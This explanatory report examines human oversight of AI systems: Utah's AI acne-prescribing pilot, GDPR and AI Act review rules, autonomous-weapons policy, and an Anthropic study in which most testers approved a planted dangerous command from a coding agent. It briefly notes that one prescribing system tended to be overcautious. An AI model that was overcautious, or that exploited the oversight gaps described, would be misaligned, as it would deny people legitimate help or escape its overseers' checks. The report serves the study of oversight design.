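Somebody first has to decide whether to use an AI system, and for what. Nolla could not decide this alone, because Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The company applied for "regulatory mitigation", in which the state relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office cannot grant this by itself. The agency that regulates the activity, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

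The office says it starts with what could go wrong, and is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. With mild acne, the possible harm is small and easy to undo. The harm is greater and harder to undo in emergency care and with controlled substances, and the office has kept both out of its prescribing pilots.

The people deciding need to know the likely harms and what patients would do without the system. They have months to find out and can still refuse. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, cited long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argued that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases could spend more time on melanoma. That may be true, but a pilot that follows only acne patients cannot test it.

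A common mistake at this stage is to let a decision about one use carry over to another. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with acne creams would be poor evidence for either. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla's parent company, guards against this mistake by limiting Nolla's exemption to what is in its written proposal and requiring all parties to sign any amendment.

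The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the system is a medical device that needed review by the federal Food and Drug Administration before launch. The state office replies in general terms that its pilots do not interfere with the agency's authority, which does not answer her question.

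### Testing the system for these patients

System validation for Nolla has to cover adults in Utah who photograph their own faces. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. To judge whether those results apply to these adults, a reviewer would need to know the tested patients' skin tones, the severity of their acne and the quality of the photographs. Nothing has reached a patient yet, so the reviewer can still change any part of the design. The state office says most applicants go through several rounds of revision.

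The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians choose the same acne treatment 90% of the time, the system is doing very well, but if they do so 99% of the time, it is noticeably worse than a colleague. Utah has used this comparison in an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other.

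Boardman and McNeish want testing to cover the human role as well. A team might show that a model is accurate but never check whether the people around it can do what the design expects of them. Nolla could test this by slipping some wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the physicians catch. An agreement rate does not measure whether physicians catch errors, because a physician who approves everything agrees every time.

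Outside clinicians and a working group from the medical board reviewed the clinical side of the pilots. The state office says third-party evaluators will now vet new proposals clinically and technically, which suggests it did not require this when it approved Nolla's.

### Setting permissions and limits

Here the state and Nolla had to decide which drugs the system may prescribe, and to whom. The state office lists these limits:

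| The system may prescribe | It may not prescribe | It must block or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid | Oral medicines that act on the whole body, oral hormonal treatments, isotretinoin, controlled substances | Patients under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, severe cases, patients with organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drug |

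Setting limits like these requires knowledge of the drugs and the system's weaknesses, but it does not have to be done quickly. The limits then apply to every prescription, including those no physician sees.

These limits fail when the system cannot detect the condition that should trigger them. A program can reliably check a drug against a list, but it can block a pregnant patient only if she reports the pregnancy, and she may not know about it. The severity limit excludes patients who score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale for grading acne, but Nolla's system assigns that score itself. If it underestimates a severe case, the rule will let the patient through while working as designed. A test of this limit therefore has to compare the system's grades with a dermatologist's.

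### Giving the task and approving a plan

With most AI agents, one person describes the task and approves the steps the agent proposes. In Nolla's pilot, different people do these two jobs. The patient describes the task by asking for treatment, answering the questions and uploading her photographs. Other people approved the treatment pathways before the launch, and the system can only choose from those.

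The patient can still correct an answer or ask for a doctor, and she can take as long as she likes, but she often doesn't know which facts matter. She might leave out a medicine because it seems unrelated to her skin. A doctor in the room could notice something odd and ask about it, whereas the approved pathway depends on the questions somebody thought to include.

Approving an agent's plan has a similar weakness. The person can reject a wrong goal or an obviously dangerous step, but will miss a fact that appears neither in the plan nor on the screen. The security analyst's agent could have presented a sensible plan for isolating the finance server without mentioning payroll.

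### Confirming each prescription

The press figures for the next stage, from ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL, differ from those of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| | Press accounts | State office |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician approves each prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| Second stage | Physicians review prescriptions daily after the system issues them, for about 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the system issues them |
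| Third stage | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians review a sample every month, covering at least 10% of prescriptions |

The difference matters to patients because a weekly review could leave a mistake in place six days longer than a daily one. The agreement binds Nolla to the attached safety protocol, so that protocol takes precedence over both descriptions.

In the first stage, the physician decides whether a treatment suits the patient. She needs the photographs, the patient's answers and enough time to form her own opinion. She can still change or refuse the prescription, because it has not yet gone to a pharmacy.

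Utah's AI office has also drafted a law that describes how this kind of check goes wrong. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, the draft of 24 November requires a "meaningful review" to cover "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The reviewer must have authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

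- looking at only some of the outputs;
- looking at an output once the patient already has it;
- confirming merely that the software worked or that somebody filled in the form;
- treating a clinician's silence as permission to go ahead;
- reviewing with a workload, a time limit or a lack of information that prevents proper judgement.

The fourth practice is Baum and Laux's switch, and the fifth describes the benefits clerk with 400 letters. Under this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot could include meaningful review. The draft, which the office calls "not set in stone", would still permit the later stages, because it lets systems act before a clinician's review if the company has an agreement like Nolla's.

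Whether a physician judges a case before or after seeing the AI system's output also matters. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which people judged a radiologist accused of malpractice. About 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI system's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Nolla could ask its physicians to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. That would take longer, but it would reduce anchoring and make the agreement rate much more informative.

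### Taking over during treatment

Acne treatment lasts for weeks, so a clinician can still take over after the system has issued a prescription. Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and clinicians are available by telehealth day and night. The system must also hand over when a condition seems to be getting worse or the patient's identity doesn't match the record. Fadul says patients who are not getting the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians".

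The clinician then decides whether to continue, change or stop the treatment. Because she first meets the patient partway through treatment, she needs the original photographs, the weekly check-ins and the system's reasons for its choice. She can stop a cream that has irritated the skin, but she cannot undo the irritation.

Takeover usually fails because nobody realises it is needed. No physician watches the patient's skin from day to day, so much depends on whether the patient recognises a problem and reports it. Money may also discourage handovers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. That aim is sensible but hard to achieve when the company must offer free consultations and clinicians' time costs money. The escalation rate that Nolla reports will be useful only if somebody also estimates how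 many cases it should have escalated.

A separate state rule requires a company to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The company must also pause the system's independent prescribing and return to having physicians review every prescription. This works only if enough physicians are available. By the third stage, the company may have staffed for reviewing a tenth of prescriptions, so a sudden return to full review could create a backlog or rushed approvals.

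### Reviewing afterwards

From the second stage on, physicians review decisions that have already taken effect. How much they can still change depends on the treatment. If a patient has been prescribed a cream to use for weeks, a physician who reviews the decision the next day can still contact her and correct the prescription, so the review keeps much of the value of prior approval. A next-day review would be almost useless for a patient who had already received a dangerous injection.

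In the third stage, the reviewer's main question also changes from whether each patient has the right treatment to whether the system still works well in general. To answer it, she needs information about groups of patients and changes over time. According to the state office's figures, up to 90% of prescriptions could then go unreviewed unless somebody reports an adverse event or a disagreement.

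Such reviews often fail because they measure activity but not quality. Boyd told KSL that companies submit "things like the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". The office's own list is more demanding and includes rates of agreement between physicians and the system, records of cases where a limit stopped the system, escalation rates and complaints. The office also says independent auditors examine decision logs and stress-test the limits.

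Boardman and McNeish recommend that a debrief also examine how people used the system and whether their controls worked. For Nolla, the most useful such data would be how long physicians spent on each of the first prescriptions and what they changed. The state's FAQ and agreement contain no results from the pilot, which has only been running since October. As a rough guide, the Doctronic slides report that the system tended to be overcautious and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks, but they give no figures.

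### Revising or withdrawing the system

The final decision is whether to keep the system, change it or stop using it. Utah has made this easier by giving every agreement an end date. Nolla's lasts twelve months, and the state may grant up to two extensions of a year each. Somebody therefore has to decide to continue, whereas in many organisations a system carries on until somebody decides to stop it. The state can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Before doing so, it would still need to consider patients partway through treatment, who would have to find another prescriber.

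Evidence of harm may arrive late, and those who see the problem may have no power to act. Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic on 20 April 2026. The board recommended suspending the pilot and argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The Utah Department of Commerce responded a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and the board could not stop it even though a large majority of its members had objected.

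The state has nevertheless revised Doctronic's agreement. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, and changed the condition for leaving the first phase. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of one familiar type of drug and ten of everything else could have allowed every drug to move to the next phase. In November, a practitioner was still authorising every request.

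A change to the model can also make earlier evidence less relevant. Boardman and McNeish consider feedback especially important after developers retrain a model or move it to new surroundings. If Nolla replaced its model midway through the second stage, the physicians' approvals from the first stage would give the state evidence about a system no longer in use.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription?

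Every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, whom the state calls the prescriber of record. Patients keep their usual rights to sue for malpractice. Nolla must insure against errors by the AI system or set aside its own money to cover them. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Under the agreement, the company is also fully responsible for monitoring the system.

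In the third stage, the physician of record may never have seen the prescription that bears their name. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition does not rule this out. A physician who understood the system, helped to set its limits and could suspend it would be in a similar position to the benefits official who is asleep while her system runs, but one who only lent their licence would be responsible for prescriptions they had no control over.

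Utah's draft law would spread responsibility more widely. According to Nonalgorithmic, anyone with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, constrain or disable a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would bring responsibility closer to the people who control the system, although a jury would still have to decide what a reasonable provider should have done.

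### Which stages do organisations neglect?

Verdiesen and colleagues' framework for looking for gaps divides control into three layers (governance, the people and organisation around the system, and the technology) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Boardman and McNeish note that it can apply to a system's whole life or to a single operation. The table applies it to Nolla's pilot, where "after" means after the system has issued a prescription.

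| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | State agencies approve the proposal with advice from outside clinicians | Published agreement sets the scope; state can stop the pilot | State audits, monthly reports, yearly report to the legislature |
| People and organisation | Company divides the work between the system and physicians | Physicians approve prescriptions in the first stage; patients can reach a clinician | Physicians review all or some prescriptions |
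| Technology | Company tests past cases and builds in the limits | System blocks or hands over excluded patients | Outside auditors examine logs and stress-test the limits |

Every cell in the table is filled, but the middle row is the weakest. The state office's public rules set figures for agreement, sampling and reporting deadlines, but do not specify how long a physician should spend on a prescription, how many one physician may review in a day or what training reviewers need. The safety protocol attached to the agreement may cover some of this. If it does not, Nolla could meet every published target even if its physicians barely look at the photographs.

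One pilot cannot show what organisations neglect in general, but Boardman and McNeish observe that discussion of human control typically focuses on how people exercise it while a system is in use, which draws attention away from the first and last columns. They cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use. An operator with the power to intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. Utah's rules avoid part of this problem because much of the control over Nolla's system comes from limits people set beforehand.

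### Making up for a missing check

Military planners often have to manage without live supervision. According to Boardman and McNeish, an enemy may cut communications, a missile defence may have to react too quickly for human supervision, or there may be more machines than people can watch. In these cases, commanders may only be able to exercise control in advance. They can restrict where and for how long a system operates and what it may do, and set conditions under which it must abort.

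The NATO group turned this idea into sample requirements for designers. One requires a system to give trained people the information they need to understand the situation in which it will later act without supervision. The group put phrases such as "sufficient time" in square brackets so that each project can replace them with testable figures. Such requirements are more practical than a general demand for control, though each project still has to justify its figures.

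Nolla's pilot makes the same kind of exchange. As physicians stop approving each prescription, the list of permitted drugs and the rules for excluding patients have to prevent the errors that the physicians would have caught. A physician might notice that a mark on a patient's cheek is not acne, and a rule can replace that judgement only if somebody foresaw the problem and the system can recognise such marks. Reviewing prescriptions later can make up for not approving them first only if staff can still reverse the harm when they find it. Tretinoin cream is a reasonable candidate for later review, but the state was right to exclude isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

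When there are several stages of control, the people at each stage may also be tempted to rely on the others. Testers may assume that physicians will catch the system's mistakes, while physicians assume that the testing was thorough. To avoid this, the team could record which stage is supposed to catch each serious error and test that stage separately.

### What would justify less checking?

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians and the system agree at least 95% of the time and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops "across hundreds of cases". Tying progress to performance is better than loosening the checks after a fixed time, but the requirement for hundreds of cases is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. Nolla would need several prescriptions per patient, or would have to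 count earlier test cases, to reach that number.

The 95% figure also allows more errors than it may seem to. If physicians disagree with 5% of recommendations in the first stage and nothing changes, about 25 of the next 500 patients will receive a treatment that a physician would have changed. That might be acceptable if the disagreements were about the strength of a cream, but not if the patients should not have had the drug at all. A percentage that is high enough for acne can also be too low for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked Tanner whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.

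Who measures agreement also matters. Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The company benefits when its physicians agree with its system, even if they are all honest. The state office says it verifies companies' key figures, but it could get stronger evidence by having outside physicians choose treatments without seeing the system's recommendations.

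The mandatory stops need a different test. If only three of the first 100 patients were pregnant, had severe acne or met another condition for exclusion, a record of no missed stops would rest on three cases. The company should test each stop with invented patients who conceal or misdescribe a condition in the ways real patients do. The state could also apply its new rule for Doctronic here and require enough cases for each drug and each level of severity before physicians stop approving them.

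Before physicians switch from reviewing every prescription afterwards to reviewing a sample, Nolla needs evidence that the problems they no longer look for will be found another way. In the third stage, that will mostly be through patients' check-ins and complaints. Nolla can test this during the second stage, while physicians are still reviewing every prescription. For each error a physician finds, the company could record whether the patient had already reported a problem or would have reached a clinician anyway. Sampling is a reasonable next step if patients report most of the serious errors promptly, but the full review should continue if physicians keep finding serious errors that patients have not noticed, however high the agreement rate is.

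## What human involvement do law and military policy require?

Utah's draft law on "meaningful review" would cover one kind of service in one state. Much broader rules, such as European data protection law and American weapons policy, already require some human involvement, but they differ in what they require of the person. The benefits office's overnight run, with a well-prepared official but no clerk, could satisfy one of these rules and violate another.

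### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan or benefit. A film recommendation normally doesn't qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

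Under joint guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22's restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If somebody routinely applies a machine's results without any real influence on them, the authorities treat the decision as fully automated. They also expect the organisation to record in its privacy risk assessment how far people are involved, and at what stage.

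The clerk who confirms 400 letters a day after seeing only a name and an outcome would not count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 to an earlier point in the process. A lender had turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It also argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision.

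The judges disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The judges reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to explain its logic to them under these rules, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the score worked. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anybody invokes it.

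After this judgment, a signature at the end of the process may not be enough. In Baum and Laux's terms, the loan officer is still a gate for the loan, but the process that produces the score has no gate. They add that their causal analysis cannot settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. The court also gave no figure for "strongly", so a bank that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores is a harder case than one that refuses 98%.

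### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of somebody's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations that settle whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

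The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already described what it expects of reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Reviewers should not apply the system's recommendation as a matter of routine. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They also have to weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The last requirement is the most demanding, because a reviewer who has only the system's input data may do little more than repeat its calculation. The benefits clerk would need the claimant's file, and probably time to telephone about a missing document.

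The larger British change is that, for most personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three European exceptions to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, the organisation still needs the person's explicit consent or a narrow legal ground based on substantial public interest.

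This weakens the incentive to employ a clerk who only clicks. If her involvement isn't meaningful, the office owes claimants the safeguards anyway, so it would do better to automate those decisions openly and give her time to reconsider the ones people contest. But the change also puts more of the work on claimants, because under the British safeguards somebody may look only at refusals that a claimant has understood and had the energy to challenge, rather than at every refusal, as under a gate.

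### The AI Act's prepared overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not turn on whether a person took part in a decision. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

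- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies them for the organisation that will use it. Under Article 26, that organisation must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve individual outputs. A supervisor who can reverse a refusal and stop the run may be enough, provided she knows the system well.

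The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

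The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The Act separately forbids the police to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on such a system's output. For those decisions, a government can therefore drop the second checker but cannot remove human judgement altogether.

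Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

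### Does a prepared overseer protect people better than a sign-off?

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 appears to. On its natural reading, they say, Article 22's rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing" requires a person to be part of the process. An office can meet that requirement without anyone exercising judgement. Article 14 requires a person who can intervene and is prepared to do so. In their summary, Article 22 concerns a human's presence in the chain of decision, while Article 14 concerns a human's effectiveness as an overseer. A claimant could therefore be safer with a capable supervisor who reads a few letters than with a clerk who confirms all of them unread.

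Baum and Laux compare a good version of one rule with a poor version of the other. Regulators and the Amsterdam court already don't count a person who only clicks as human involvement, so in practice applying Article 22 also means asking whether the person has authority and competence. A careful clerk with the full file can help each claimant, but a supervisor who watches the refusal rate will usually notice a problem only after it has affected several people. Baum and Laux's claim is consistent with this objection, because it concerns the wording of Article 22 and a "well-implemented" switch.

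Proving that an overseer is effective is also harder than proving that someone signed off. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and that effectiveness depends on a complex mixture of technical, individual and contextual factors. An inspector can check in minutes whether somebody confirmed a letter, but may need weeks of records to show whether a supervisor would have caught a bad letter.

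Article 22 also gives claimants a right they can take to a regulator or a court, while Article 14 mainly places a duty on the company that designs the system and gives claimants no matching right to competent oversight. From December 2027, a benefits office in the EU will have to comply with both. It could do so with the two separate roles Baum and Laux recommend: a clerk who really decides, and an independent supervisor who monitors how the clerk and the system perform together.

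### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in American weapons

Military rules have to cover decisions that must be made too quickly for an official to review. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, set its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

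The directive does not require a person to approve or steer each attack. According to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the policy requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. What is "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the surroundings, so the directive sets no minimum that applies to every attack.

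The firmer requirements concern what people do beforehand. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adaptive adversary. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further operator input before continuing. Trained operators must have an interface they can easily understand, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review, including supervised ones that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

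Early in 2026 the department and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about how far a supplier could impose conditions on the use of its models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures in March, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Neither ruling decided how much human control a weapon needs.

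OpenAI reached an agreement with the department during the same dispute. Under the terms OpenAI published, the department may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The terms cite the 2023 directive, which does not require a person to control each attack, so the clause adds little to the directive. Anthropic's exception would have gone further by ruling out a use that the policy permits.

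### What the United Nations talks agreed

No treaty regulates autonomous weapons specifically. According to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, such weapons are not unlawful in themselves, but whoever uses them must follow the existing law of war. People can do in advance some of the weighing that this law requires. The paper's legal and ethical doubts concern judgements that somebody has to make on the spot.

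The UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block an agreement. After three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 with elements for a possible future instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats the following week. According to the summary of the main elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, control and human judgment are required to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

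The experts had to agree on which weapons this covers. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), quotes the description they adopted: a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that this description judges a combination by what it can do. In a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, it is not always possible to know in advance which parts belong to the autonomous weapon, and equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review.

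Whether a system fits the description also depends on who chose the target. Before the report's adoption, the chair read out an understanding, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that distinguishes two cases. In the first, the people planning or carrying out an attack pick out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. In the second, they give the weapon a category and it determines which objects belong. Only the second clearly places the system within the description. For example, a commander who orders the weapon to attack "tanks", rather than one identified column of tanks, leaves the choice of targets to the machine.

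### Two words in a different order

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session the chair had reversed the order, to "control and human judgment". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Israel's representative argued that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon while it operates, whereas people might instead exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Greece's representative preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

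The chair had raised the same issue in a 2025 consultation. He asked states whether complying with the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before that point. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions.

Singapore's delegate objected on practical grounds to a proposal that would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. The delegate said an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This argument is persuasive for air defence, where the targets are missiles and the area is small. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a town for several hours, because somebody would have time to call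 it off.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a position between these. Its representative said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, meaning they can anticipate, direct and limit those effects, but agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon. The ICRC would rule out the weapons that make this hardest and restrict the rest. It wanted the remaining weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, since a building that is a lawful target only because soldiers are using it may be a civilian building again by the time the weapon strikes. It also wanted to restore the draft's mention of the number of engagements.

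Delegates then argued over whether such restrictions would be compulsory. Bangladesh's representative objected that wording such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC's representative read "can" more strictly, as a requirement that users be able to impose the limits, even if they do not always do so. Canada's representative said that the measures should depend on context and were neither existing obligations nor a list that states must follow in full. Under the ICRC's reading, a commander needs a weapon that she can confine to a particular valley for an hour, whereas under Canada's she might decide that another kind of control is enough.

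The adopted report did not end these disagreements. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegation said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. According to United Nations records, Russia's delegation welcomed the report a week later but insisted that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria's delegation complained that a few countries had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

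Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November, but negotiations did not follow. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that one could also view it pessimistically. The experts' report commits governments politically to the idea that human judgement has a part in the use of these weapons, but it gives a court very little to enforce beyond existing law.

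### Gate, switch or limits

The rules divide according to what would happen if the person did nothing.

| Rule | What it asks of a person | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in a significant decision, unless an exception applies | Gate; under the contract and consent exceptions, a switch that the affected person can ask somebody to use |
| UK rules since 2026 | Reconsider an automated decision on request; take a real part if it uses sensitive data and no exception applies | Mostly a switch; a gate for some sensitive data |
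| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand and monitor the system, and be able to override or stop it | Switch |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Verify a biometric match before anybody acts on it | Gate, with wide exceptions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Mainly limits set beforehand, with ways to deactivate the weapon |
| UN experts' report, 2026 | Exercise control and judgement sufficient to comply with the law of war | Limits can be enough on many states' reading; not binding |

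The official who sets the limits for the overnight benefits run could probably meet the standard in Article 14 if she can also reverse an award and halt the run. Under Article 22, the run would need a national law authorising it, because an award has legal effects even when the claimant is pleased with it. In Britain, the office could run the system without such a law if it offered the safeguards and no claim relied on medical records.

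## Can a person check every step an AI system takes?

A rule that requires a person to take part in every decision works only if that person can keep up, and critics argue that with many AI systems nobody can. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, faster than anyone can read them. Most are harmless and look much alike, so reviewers have little reason to read closely, and even a careful reviewer may find the rare dangerous one hard to recognise. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake may spread before anyone sees it.

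Coding agents offer a good test of this criticism. A common safeguard has been to ask the user to approve each command, and one developer has counted users' responses.

### One dangerous command among many

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then changed the default on most of its subscription plans to an automated check that screens each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

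The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests as they appeared. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that the check let through, so adding their review to the check would have stopped 943 commands and raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%.

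Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, a decline in attention from approving many similar requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, because more than four in five testers approved the command even before they had much chance to tire. They may have brought the habit of clicking from earlier work, assumed that nothing in a test could be dangerous, or not understood the commands. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

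The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose customer database was at risk might well read more carefully. But the command was plainly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent that the prompts slow down. It reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. It does not report how often the check blocks safe commands, which a fair comparison would need.

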